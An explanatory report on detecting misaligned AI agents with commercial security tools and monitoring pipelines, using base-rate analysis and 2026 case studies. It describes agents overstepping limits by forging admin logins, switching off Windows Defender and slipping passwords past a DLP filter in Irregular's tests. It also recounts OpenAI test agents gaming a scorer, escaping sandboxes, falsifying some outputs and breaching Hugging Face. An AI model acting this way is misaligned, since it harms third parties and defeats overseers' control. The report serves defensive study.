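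This works only if the rule covers the agent. Microsoft's *Understand how agents change your data security posture* explains that existing policies apply to a new employee through group membership, but an administrator has to add a new agent to each policy. Coverage also depends on the type of agent. DLP covers agents built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making them, but not those in Security Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for security teams.

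Microsoft automatically turns on auditing and detection of sensitive data for agents managed through Agent 365. If an agent that nobody had added to the DLP policy leaked data, the leak would therefore be recorded, but nothing would stop it. When DLP blocks a message, the agent is unaware of the block, so Microsoft tells the agent's owner to monitor the policy and check how blocks affect later steps.

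If the agent instead reads the same application and explains the invention in an ordinary three-paragraph email, the form's wording is gone, so the fingerprint doesn't match. There is also no card number or other fixed pattern to find. DLP rules can use labels such as "Confidential" that companies attach to files, but Microsoft says that new content written by Agent 365 agents doesn't inherit the labels of its sources. A machine-learning classifier might recognise what the email is about, but only if the company has one suited to that material.

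Companies use language models to summarise and reword documents, so an honest agent that misjudges who should receive a summary can cause the same leak as a misaligned one. Employees can reword secrets too, but an agent can reword a whole archive in an afternoon.

*Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) tested AI agent systems for privacy leaks, judging their output both by exact matches and by meaning. In 12 samples, exact matching missed output that gave away useful information.

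Tools that judge meaning can close part of this gap. *AgentLeak* (2026), a test of privacy leaks in multi-agent systems, combines three detection methods. The first looks for planted markers, and the second for standard formats such as social security numbers. The third uses a language model to judge whether a passage discloses private information in other words. On English text, the third method missed 7.4% of leaks and wrongly flagged fewer than 5% of harmless cases.

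That is much better than pattern matching could do on reworded text, but the test was easier than what a company faces. The judge had a known set of secrets to compare each passage with, while few companies have a list of everything they would not want an agent to reveal. Companies also have so many messages to check that even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

### Identity tools and the limits of permission

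Suppose an agent that compiles sales reports tries to open the payroll system. If identity governance hasn't given its account access, the system blocks the attempt, whether an outsider planted the request in an email, the model has an aim of its own or the agent has misunderstood its task. This control works without knowing the motive, which EDR data often can't reveal.

The refusal also creates an event that other software can use. Microsoft's Entra ID Protection analyses the behaviour of agents' accounts. It has separate detections for failed attempts to access resources the agent isn't authorised to use, access to unfamiliar resources, and sudden increases in logins.

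A flagged agent appears in a report of risky agents. An administrator can disable it or confirm that it has been compromised, which sets its risk level to high and can trigger a rule that blocks it. At present all these detections are offline, meaning the software makes them after the event. The agent's attempt to get into payroll fails immediately, but the warning comes later.

Microsoft explains most of these detections as possible signs of an attacker. A failed attempt, for example, can mean an attacker is trying to reuse the agent's login token. An administrator who looks for an attacker and finds none may mark the agent as safe. Microsoft says that doing so also sets the system to avoid flagging similar activity, so a mistaken verdict on a misaligned agent could suppress the next warning, which is the same risk that tuning creates in EDR.

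Identity tools are little help when an agent misuses access it is supposed to have. Suppose an agent that pays the company's suppliers pays an invoice for work nobody did. It uses the right account and the right system, and it has permission to make payments. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that a network rule allowing an agent to reach a payment service doesn't determine which payments it may make. A company can limit the damage with narrower permissions, such as a maximum amount or a list of approved suppliers, but a false invoice from an approved supplier for less than the maximum would still go through.

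Many companies do not set even the basic limits well. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), a survey of 228 IT and security professionals, 74% said agents often receive more access than they need. Aembit, which sells access management for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, so it had an interest in finding a problem. Still, the result fits the cases in which users had switched off their agents' requests for permission.

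### Which agent did it?

Even a complete log may not show who was responsible. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 68% of respondents said their organisation couldn't clearly distinguish an AI agent's activity from a person's. Shared identities may explain this, since 43% used shared service accounts for agents and 31% let agents work under a human user's identity.

An agent that uses an employee's login appears under the employee's name, and according to *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, every later log also records the employee's name. If ten agents share one service account, the company can tell that one of them deleted a file, but not which one.

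This makes any investigation harder, but it is a particular problem with misaligned AI. A company that catches one agent misbehaving needs to find everything else the same model has done, because other copies probably have the same flaw. If the logs list half of that work under employees' names, the company can't separate it from what the employees did themselves and may blame the wrong person.

DTEX tries to distinguish an agent from the employee by behaviour on the computer. Signs of an agent include bursts of new programs, regularly timed network traffic and the absence of other signals that a person at the keyboard produces. These signs can help on a laptop, but the logs of an online service that received only the employee's login still won't contain the agent's name.

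A better solution is for the agent to present a credential that identifies both itself and the person who authorised it, so that the service can log both. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this "delegated authority". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that such credentials also have a narrow scope and a time limit, and that agents should be unable to pass them on.

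The Singapore document also recommends that companies verify an agent again when its underlying model changes. This matters for misalignment because an agent can keep its name and permissions after its model is replaced. A log that records only the agent's name would not show which model was responsible for a harmful action.

When several agents work together, monitoring needs to trace each action back to the person who requested it, as well as identify the agent that took it. An employee might ask one agent for a report, which passes part of the job to a second, which asks a third to update a customer's record. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that each agent can have a valid identity while the link back to the employee's request gets lost, which it calls the "attribution gap". The log would show which agent changed the record, but not whether anyone had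 wanted it changed. Whether anyone wanted the change is the central question in detecting a misaligned agent, because its harmful actions are the ones nobody asked for.

Companies will probably pay for better attribution because they need it for audits and for finding ordinary faults. It could also improve safety against misaligned models, even if that isn't why they buy it.

### Agents against controls in a simulated company

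*Emergent Cyber Behavior*, published by the security company Irregular in March 2026, tested what agents do when security controls block their work. Irregular built a working network for a fictional firm called MegaCorp and gave routine jobs to agents based on publicly available models. The agents' standing instructions stressed urgency and persistence (a lead agent's included "Do not take no for an answer!") but didn't mention hacking or security.

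In the first scenario, a user wanted to know who the next chief executive would be, and the answer was in a restricted document on the company's internal wiki. A research agent tried to open the document, was refused and reported this to the lead agent, which kept demanding results. The research agent then found a weakness in the wiki's software, forged an administrator's login and read the document. A firewall meant to filter out malicious web traffic did not react, because the forged login looked valid.

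In the second scenario, someone asked an agent that ran a backup server to download a file that turned out to be malware. Windows Defender, Microsoft's built-in protection, blocked it. In some runs the agent persisted. It tried to switch Defender off, but its account lacked the privileges. In the run that Irregular describes, it then found an administrator's password in a script, used it to switch Defender off and completed the download.

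The third scenario involved two agents that wrote and reviewed social media posts. A malicious user told them to publish a system's password and claimed that management had approved. The agents refused in most runs, but in some, one agent persuaded the other to comply. In those runs, a DLP filter blocked the post, and the agents then found a way to get the password past it.

Irregular's summary says agents behaved this way in "a meaningful fraction of runs", but neither the summary nor the full report gives a rate. The full report describes refusal as the likely outcome in the second scenario and the usual one in the third.

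The Irish Examiner's *"Exploit every vulnerability"* reported that the agents published passwords "without being asked to do so", but the malicious user had asked for the password to appear in the post. Nobody had asked the agents to bypass the filter. The second scenario also began with a harmful request, so neither of these is a clear case of a model misbehaving unprompted. The first scenario comes closer, although the lead agent had instructions to make others work around obstacles.

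Irregular is only partly convincing when it argues that the controls failed because they were designed for a different threat, and not because MegaCorp had set them up badly. An administrator's password in a readable script would help a human intruder just as much, and Irregular calls leaving one there a common bad practice. The low-privilege account did stop the agent until it found the password. The scenario supports limiting access, provided the company also removes any passwords that would let an agent escape the limits.

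Defender and the DLP filter each blocked the first attempt, and each block could have served as a warning. Irregular's list of MegaCorp's defences doesn't include a security team reviewing such events. The tests therefore show that a block alone may not stop an agent, but they don't show that analysts who received an alert would have missed what followed. Irregular recommends watching for agents that push against their limits and telling agents explicitly when to stop.

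### Harms and tools compared

The table assumes that the company's policies cover the agent without exemptions, so real coverage will often be worse.

| Harmful action | EDR | DLP | Identity tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unlocking passwords saved in a browser** | Often blocks or alerts | Nothing until data leaves | Don't detect the access, but limit what a stolen login can reach |
| **Installing a program that restarts itself** | Often alerts, but the purpose may be unclear | Nothing | Little, unless it needs administrator rights |
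| **Switching off endpoint protection** | May alert before it stops working | Nothing | Prevent it if the agent has no administrator rights or password |
| **Opening a system without permission** | Little | Nothing | Refuse at once, alert later |
| **Emailing a confidential form** | Records a connection at most | Can recognise and block it | Prevent it only if the agent can't open the form |
| **Emailing the same information reworded** | Records a connection at most | Usually misses it | Prevent it only if the agent can't open the source |
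| **Paying a false invoice with valid access** | Nothing distinctive | Nothing distinctive | Can cap the amount, but the payment looks authorised |
| **Weakening code or reporting false results** | Records an ordinary file change | Nothing | Record authorised work, if anything |

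## Can a security team pick out rare misbehaviour among ordinary alerts?

When harmful actions are very rare, almost every alert is false, even if the detection tool is accurate. A team that checks every alert by hand will run out of time or stop paying attention. Requiring two signals instead of one, or having an AI model read the alerts first, can greatly reduce the number of false alerts. But these remedies work only if the signals or reviewers make different mistakes, and with AI agents they often make the same ones.

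### Why most alerts are false

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, gives the chance that an alert is true:

P(harmful | alert) = P(alert | harmful) × P(harmful) ÷ P(alert)

The vertical bar means "given", so the left side is the chance that an action was harmful, given that it raised an alert. On the right, P(alert | harmful) is the tool's detection rate, and P(harmful) is the base rate, the share of all actions that are harmful. P(alert) is the share of all actions that raise an alert, whether harmful or not.

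People tend to forget the base rate. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), illustrates this with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

Axelsson then applies the rule to a small computer network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. A detector that caught both intrusions and wrongly flagged one harmless event in 100,000 would raise about three alarms a day, two of them true. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms would be true.

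AI agents can produce far more events than that. Suppose a company's agents perform 10 million actions a day, 10 of them harmful. Its monitoring tool detects 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. The tool would raise 9 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones each day, so fewer than one alert in 1,000 would be true. At ten minutes per alert, the figure SANS used, checking them all would take more than 200 analysts.

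A better detection rate would hardly help, since catching all ten harmful actions would add only one true alert. The false-positive rate matters much more:

| Harmless actions wrongly flagged | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are true | Hours to check them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.09% | 1,670 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 170 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 8% | 18 |
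| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 47% | 3 |

About half the alerts would be true only if the tool wrongly flagged no more than about one harmless action in a million.

These results depend heavily on the base rate, which nobody knows. If 2% of actions were harmful, roughly the rate in Google DeepMind's sabotage simulations, about 95% of the same tool's alerts would be true. Serious misbehaviour is probably much rarer. In 2026, after its models had broken into outside systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training. It found four incidents involving seven runs, or about one run in 69 million. Anthropic was searching for one kind of serious harm, so the rate for all misbehaviour could be far higher.

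### What a second alert adds

Odds, the number of harmful actions for each harmless one, make it easier to see how alerts combine. At the invented company, the odds that an action is harmful are about one to a million. An alert multiplies these odds by the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate, or 0.9 ÷ 0.001 = 900. After one alert, the odds are about 900 to a million, a probability of less than 0.1%.

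If a second, independent tool with the same error rates also flags the action, the odds that it is harmful rise by another factor of 900, to 810,000 to a million, or a probability of about 45%. Only about 18 actions a day would trigger both tools, 8 of them harmful, and one analyst could check them in three hours. But if the company checks only those actions, it misses about two harmful actions a day instead of one.

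The tools are independent if a harmless action that triggers one is no more likely than other harmless actions to trigger the second. Honest agents violate this condition when they retry a blocked action and set off a second rule, as Codex did in the Sophos study. If half of the company's false alerts led to a second false alert, the company would see about 5,000 false pairs a day alongside the 8 true ones. Only 0.16% of pairs would be true, and the second alert would multiply the odds that an alert is true by 1.8 instead of 900.

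Security teams have long had to choose between acting on every signal, which is expensive, and ignoring signals, which makes the detector useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses a middle option, "waiting-time policies", in which the team waits to see whether more signals arrive before acting. Waiting is less useful with AI agents, because several alerts in ten minutes may all come from one honest attempt to get round an obstacle, and a harmful agent may finish before the wait is over.

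Combining different kinds of evidence should work better than combining two rules on the same computer. If a user asks an agent to move saved passwords to a new browser, an endpoint rule may flag the access, but a monitor that reads the request should not.

A team can also have its monitor judge whole sessions instead of single actions. Axelsson uses the term "unit of analysis" for the problem of how much data a detector must examine before it can detect an intrusion or be said to have missed one. If the company's 10 million actions are split into 10,000 sessions of 1,000, and the ten harmful actions fall in different sessions, one session in 1,000 is harmful. A monitor that judged whole sessions with the same error rates as before would raise 9 true alerts and 10 false ones.

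But those error rates would be much harder to achieve, because a long session contains many unusual but harmless steps. If the original tool's false alerts occurred at random, nearly two thirds of honest sessions would contain at least one. The monitor would have to evaluate the session as a whole and identify the reason for each unusual step.

### How much people can review

Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations, paper mills and large ships. Those studies suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm system by the time half its alarms are false. By that standard, analysts might stop paying attention even if alarms required two independent alerts, since only 45% of those alarms would be real.

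Something similar happens when people supervise AI agents directly. In its first risk report of 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Code usually asks staff to approve any command not on their list of allowed commands. The company judged this review weak, probably because almost none of the commands were malicious and users had become less careful. Most users also approved code changes and simple commands automatically.

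The same report describes a second layer of monitoring, in which a Claude model checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands that Claude Code produced for more than 90% of employees. It flagged about 10,000 items a week. Another Claude model removed common kinds of false positive, and a summarising tool condensed the rest. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week. By August, about 50 cases a week reached manual review, according to a commentary on the company's next report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

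Checking a small random sample of alerts has some value. One analyst at the invented company could check 48 alerts in an eight-hour day and would find a true one about every 23 days, after the agents had taken about 230 harmful actions. This might be good enough for a lasting fault that every copy of a model shares, because one confirmed case would justify searching the rest of the model's work. Sampling offers almost no protection against a single action that does serious damage at once.

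### How to measure the whole process

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) paper by Jørgensen and Homewood, looks at how AI companies test systems for monitoring AI agents. The monitoring process it describes has two main steps. AI models called monitors read transcripts of agents' actions and flag suspicious ones, then human reviewers judge the flagged activity and decide how to respond. Offline monitoring happens after an agent acts, so it can limit further harm but can't stop the action itself.

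A harmful action leads to a response only if the company monitors that activity, the monitor flags it, any later filter keeps the alert, and the reviewer recognises the action as harmful. The share of attacks caught is therefore the product of the rates at each stage. Suppose a company monitors half of its agents' work, its monitor flags 90% of the attacks in that work, its filters keep half of those alerts, and its reviewers recognise 80% of the attacks they see. That company would catch 18% of attacks.

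OpenAI and Anthropic test their monitors on synthetic attacks, transcripts made to contain the kind of harm a misaligned model might do. GovAI concludes that outsiders can't judge how well the monitors work overall from what the two companies publish. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags everything employees flag independently, but this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases. Anthropic reports how often its monitor flags synthetic attacks, but not how often those attacks reach a human reviewer.

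In Anthropic's first report of 2026, the monitor caught 91% of 187 subtle synthetic attacks, but the company had not evaluated the filter that came next. The monitor also caught all five real transcripts that staff had edited to include harmful actions. Five is too few to show much, because a monitor that caught only 60% of such cases would still catch all five about one time in 13.

GovAI recommends that companies do five things:

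- Report what fraction of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment.
- Report what fraction of synthetic attacks reach human review.
- Report what fraction of those attacks the reviewers escalate.
- Report how long it takes to detect an attack.
- Make synthetic attacks resemble the real attacks they stand for, since the second and third figures mean little otherwise.

The first recommendation matters because a monitor can't flag what it never reads. According to the commentary on Anthropic's August report, the company's monitors read all of some kinds of internal traffic but only 0.2% of another. At that rate, even a perfect monitor would miss 499 of every 500 harmful outputs. The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all occurred in the traffic monitored at 0.2%. At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*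 said the company had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents.

The five recommendations don't include the false-positive rate, although it largely determines how much work reviewers have. The second recommendation partly makes up for this, because if people can read only 50 cases a week, a synthetic attack is unlikely to reach them unless the earlier stages remove nearly all the false alerts. The third could give too favourable a result if reviewers know a test is under way, so companies should probably put synthetic attacks into the ordinary queue unannounced.

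Outside evaluators could check these figures. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving them the same access as a developer's own staff. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worked this way at Anthropic for three weeks in 2026. It tested which activity the monitors covered and how accurate they were, but its published account doesn't mention the later stages. Those stages need testing too, because Anthropic has sometimes changed its filters without checking whether they then discard more true alerts (Charnock et al., 2026).

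### Can AI models do the reviewing?

Analysts' time is a bottleneck, because they have to find out why something odd happened and understand the code involved. *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*, an online essay, argues that cheap and capable AI will "drastically widen that bottleneck". It also suggests that an AI model could examine every command before it runs, block the most suspicious and mark others for later review.

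In the invented example, AI triage works like a second alert. A reviewing model that kept 90% of the true alerts and discarded 99% of the false ones would leave 8 true alerts and about 100 false ones a day. People could check these in about 18 hours, so the company would need two or three analysts instead of more than 200. Discarding 99.9% of the false alerts would leave 18 alerts a day in total, as the two independent tools did. This standard is demanding because the reviewing model receives only cases that have already been flagged as suspicious.

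When the essay appeared, one commenter thought AI models would be much too unreliable for this, even if nobody was trying to fool them. Models now do such work on a scale that people could not match. In Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, a first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. At ten minutes per transcript, people would have needed about 190,000 working days to review them.

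Anthropic also used a model to look for human misuse, after finding that its filters against biological weapons had been off for some contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from authorised testing, and one person could read those 62 in a day or two.

AI triage can be expensive. Charnock and colleagues note that running the most capable monitors on all traffic costs a great deal, so developers often use cheaper ones for most of it. *Training Deliberative Monitors for Black-Box Scheming Detection* offers a way to lower the cost by training a smaller model to detect scheming. After this training, Qwen3.5-27B, a relatively small open model, detected scheming better than several small commercial models and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

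People still have to decide whether to suspend an account or stop a project. They also need to check a sample of the alerts the AI dismissed, because otherwise no one would know when it had dismissed a true one.

### When the reviewer shares the fault

The calculation for AI triage assumed that the reviewing model would recognise 90% of the harmful actions it saw. That figure could be far lower if the reviewing model shares the fault of the model it reviews. At 10%, about one true alert a day would reach the analysts instead of eight. The queue would also be slightly shorter, so the team might think the system was working better.

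An agent's reasoning can mislead a monitor even when the agent isn't trying to deceive it. A monitor trained similarly to the agent may accept the same bad justification. Anthropic tested new offline monitors on three of its four incidents, and they would have missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5, because the agent's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the targets were simulated. Anthropic found no sign that the agent was trying to evade oversight. The monitor adopted the agent's mistake, but this doesn't prove that the two shared a flaw.

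One remedy is to show the reviewer less. Anthropic gave separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual actions without the preceding context, and these copies were much more likely than the original agent to recognise signs of a real system. The essay on AI and computer security similarly suggests that reviewers don't always need to see text written by the party under suspicion. However, Charnock and colleagues cite a METR finding that monitors catch more on average when they can read an agent's reasoning. A company could use two reviewers, one with the reasoning and one without, and pass a case to a person if either objects. This would catch more harm but also produce more false alerts.

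A covertly misaligned reviewer would be a worse problem, since it might recognise harm and let it through. The essay assumes trusted reviewers and says that anyone worried about scheming models would need other measures, mostly sting operations. A sting could involve planting known attacks to see whether the reviewer reports them.

Anthropic's monitor, filter and summarising tool were all Claude models reviewing the work of other Claude models. In the same report, the company said it trusted Claude models as evaluators mainly because humans had spent dozens of hours reviewing their output, and partly because Claude Opus 4.5 had behaved well in real use. This is reasonable evidence against frequent or obvious errors but weaker evidence against a rare fault, because people checking the models' decisions face the same base-rate problem as an analyst checking alerts.

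Using another vendor's model as the reviewer would reduce this risk but not remove it. Companies that buy their agents can do this more easily than a developer that relies on its own models, but many of these companies lack the systems to use such a reviewer well. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, write that businesses from banking to healthcare are giving agents critical work without the monitoring infrastructure that regulators and safety experts assume they have.

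## What detected the AI agents that attacked outside systems in 2026?

General-purpose security tools raised the alarm in the two best-documented attacks by AI agents in 2026, although the tools weren't designed to watch AI agents. In the larger attack, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. By then OpenAI had received two alerts, and some of its staff had noticed agents doing things they weren't allowed to do. But people misjudged the warnings or fixed too little to prevent the break-in.

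The case is a useful test of commercial monitoring because no outsider was steering the agents. OpenAI describes their behaviour as misaligned. The agents started with access OpenAI had given them and worked at machine speed. Most were copies of one model and shared its faults.

### The warnings before the break-in

In July, OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit weaknesses in software. According to its technical report on the incident, the company ran the test in sandboxes, isolated environments with no direct internet connection. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests so that the test would measure the models' full abilities. The agents could still install software from an internal server running a product called Artifactory.

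Many agents shared that server, and in May some that were in training began leaving notes for each other on it. In the first known note, an agent asked for a missing file. Other agents found the notes and added their own, creating what OpenAI calls a message board. By May 26, agents had also used the server to reach the internet. Around then, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI's report describes no response to these findings.

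On June 27, a security monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which services respond. Intruders often begin this way. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that this was a month after the internal team's sighting. Agents had gained administrator rights on the server the day before the alert, but OpenAI took another eight days to discover this.

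OpenAI discovered the compromise because of an outage. The agents sent the server so much traffic that it stopped working late on July 4, and OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 5. This time responders found an account that the agents had created and signs that they controlled the server. OpenAI took the server offline the same day, cancelled the agents' credentials, built a replacement and blocked the weakness the agents had used. It restarted its hacking tests on July 7. By just after midnight on July 8, less than two days after the new server came online, agents had reached the internet again.

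These attackers were OpenAI's own test runs, so restarting the tests also restarted the attackers. Closing a hole makes more sense against an outside attacker, who then has to find another way in. The main model had also been in training during the weeks when agents had the message board and unintended internet access.

One team at OpenAI had seen the message board in May, and responders had found it on June 27. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about it or understand its significance.

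### How Hugging Face found the intruder

The agents first obtained confidential data from a Hugging Face server early on Saturday, July 11. That afternoon they began running their own commands there, and in under 13 hours they went from controlling one small part of the system to administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to software that looks for anomalies in the company's security records. A language model separates real signals from everyday noise in the results, and the correlation between several signals exposed the intrusion. According to SANS, the agents' early exploration appeared only as low-confidence probes, each too weak to escalate. A company that judged each alert separately could easily have dismissed them all.

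Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13, about two days after they first took data. It has since changed its alerts so that a severe signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response.

The attack had already weakened considerably by the time of the cut-off. Many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, had stopped running at the same moment early on July 12. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) couldn't establish why, but suggests that some outside process ended their runs. So although Hugging Face's tools detected the attack, the case doesn't show that its staff could have contained hundreds of agents at full activity.

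Hugging Face also used language models in its investigation to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an open model run on its own computers. A security team that plans to investigate agents with AI needs to check in advance that the model won't block its requests.

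Hugging Face treated the agents as it would any intruder. It cancelled stolen credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the incident to the police, all without knowing which model was involved or who was running it. This supports McKerchar's claim that the same controls stop human attackers and AI agents, at least for the company under attack.

### Would another company's tools have caught it?

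After the incident, Elastic used public accounts of the attack to match each stage to detection rules it already sold, and listed more than 40 rules. Some raise an alert when a program that processes data unexpectedly opens a command shell. Others look for a program collecting passwords, for unusual use of those passwords, or for connections to unfamiliar addresses.

The list makes it plausible that a company with good conventional tools would have noticed something, but it isn't a test of whether the rules work. Elastic chose the rules after the attack, from published descriptions, and replayed the attack through its software with mock data. It doesn't claim complete coverage, and it excludes agents built to evade its rules. It doesn't say how many harmless events the rules would flag.

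Several of the rules look for programs started by known AI tools, such as coding agents. These rules would probably have been little use on Hugging Face's servers, because the attacking agents were running at OpenAI and the harmful commands came from Hugging Face's own data-processing software.

Elastic also lists signs that helped Hugging Face's responders recognise an AI attacker. The agents repeated actions that had already succeeded, and followed skilled moves with pointless or badly formed commands. Their searches contained terms from the test they were taking, which revealed their aim. Elastic recommends using such signs as context for other alerts, not as grounds for blocking.

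### How OpenAI made the connection

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

On July 19, OpenAI's security monitoring tool flagged unusual requests to the systems that control who may access what. The requests came from accounts associated with the internal software server. Responders linked them to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, the agents took control of more of OpenAI's research systems. Responders later removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

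On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. It contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's server and the same outside storage account. Nine days after the break-in began, the two companies concluded that they were probably investigating the same incident.

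In its first public statement, OpenAI said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This is accurate, but the July 19 alert was triggered by agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, not by the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended almost a week earlier. OpenAI says the attacks on its own systems played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems after July 13, the company might have learned of its role only from Hugging Face.

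OpenAI's three alerts concerned only its own network, server and accounts, even though the agents were using other people's credentials and taking another company's data. Security tools normally protect the organisation that buys them, but in this case that left the victim to detect the most serious harm.

### Which of the four tests did monitoring fail?

OpenAI's tools recorded the agents' activity fairly well, including the port sweep, the outage and the identity calls. On July 9, the company's network controls also blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent soon found another route. The block came about a day and a half before the break-in, and OpenAI's report doesn't mention an alert after it.

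The largest gap was in monitoring the agents' transcripts. OpenAI had these transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, but it had focused its chain-of-thought monitoring on coding agents that staff used internally and used it less on research runs like these.

Recognising that the activity was wrong was harder than detecting it. Responders confirmed the activity behind the June 27 alert, so it wasn't a false positive, but they then had to decide whether the activity was acceptable. OpenAI doesn't say why the on-call staff let the run continue. However, scanning a network can look like part of the job when an agent is taking a hacking test, and network logs don't record the test's intended limits.

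According to METR, the agents' instructions made clear that an agent should use only one specified weakness in one target program. A reviewer who compared those instructions with the agents' actions would have had good grounds to stop the run, even without knowing that the agents would later attack another company.

On June 27, OpenAI staff investigated but let the run continue. On July 5, they repaired the server the same day but didn't address the agents' behaviour. On July 19, they stopped the runs, but only after several hours. OpenAI hadn't yet built tools to stop all tests of one kind at once, and is now developing them.

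June 27 was a Saturday, and July 5 and July 19 were Sundays, which may not have helped. Many security teams work at weekends, but the people who can explain an unusual experiment, or have the authority to cancel it, may be away.

The tools might not have kept working if the agents had acted against them. On July 19, agents reached credentials belonging to OpenAI's monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that they used these to interfere with the tool, and the alert had already gone out, but the company recommends assuming that models may attack the systems meant to control them.

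The transcripts may also be less reliable than they seem. METR found that agents had falsified some of the output in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, always in small and obvious tests. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors ultimately see. These findings are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records.

### OpenAI's tests with hindsight

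OpenAI has since extended chain-of-thought monitoring to training and testing of its most advanced models. It says its current system would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

OpenAI also tested "auto-review", a feature it offers to customers of its coding agent, Codex. Before an agent takes an action that needs special permission, a second model reviews the action and can block it or ask the user. In preliminary experiments on records from the incident, the second model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run OpenAI tried.

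The METR investigation gives some reason to believe these claims. Many agents wrote openly that they were going beyond their task. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Hugging Face's security tools had no access to such statements, but a monitor reading the transcript would easily identify the problem.

Still, OpenAI made both judgments about its own products in hindsight, and it had revised its chain-of-thought monitoring after the incident, when it already knew what to look for. It doesn't report how often either system would flag harmless runs, so outsiders can't tell how many other alerts the security team would have received that day. It also doesn't say how many runs it used to test auto-review. METR didn't check either claim because its investigation didn't cover the effectiveness of safeguards.

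Even if the first claim is right, paging staff earlier would have helped only if someone had acted on the page. OpenAI staff had seen related activity more than six weeks before the break-in, and the company had an alert two weeks before it, so a page the day before would have been its third or fourth warning.

For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects the teams it pages to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule would probably have required responders to pause the run on June 27, since they had confirmed that the activity was real. But it still depends on someone classing the alert as severe. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers a page.

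The tests ran without the filters, instructions and reviewing model that OpenAI uses in its products, so its customers would have had more protection than its researchers did. In another preliminary experiment, adding the instructions and software from Codex reduced the agents' tendency to break into systems outside the task by more than 99%. This suggests that an ordinary Codex user is much less likely to see such behaviour. The result is less reassuring about AI developers, because they run their most capable models with the fewest restrictions.

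### What the agents were trying to do

Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the agents' behaviour. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board between July 8 and 13, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the attackers ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already publicly available.

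The agents attacked outside systems mostly to cheat on a test. Some of the test's tasks were impossible, or nearly so. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's internal testing, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. A company with a limited monitoring budget could therefore concentrate on agents that are stuck.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. They believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify answers obtained this way, so they set out to fool it. OpenAI wasn't actually using a scorer that read transcripts. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood Research member of the team, describes the attack on Hugging Face as an offshoot of this effort to fool the scorer. In an analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour,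 97 were interested in information about the scorer or access to it.

The agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks that blocked them, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to hide from people. The clearest examples were misleading descriptions on files and code that the agents submitted to Hugging Face. OpenAI's review also found little evidence that the agents tried to deceive human reviewers.

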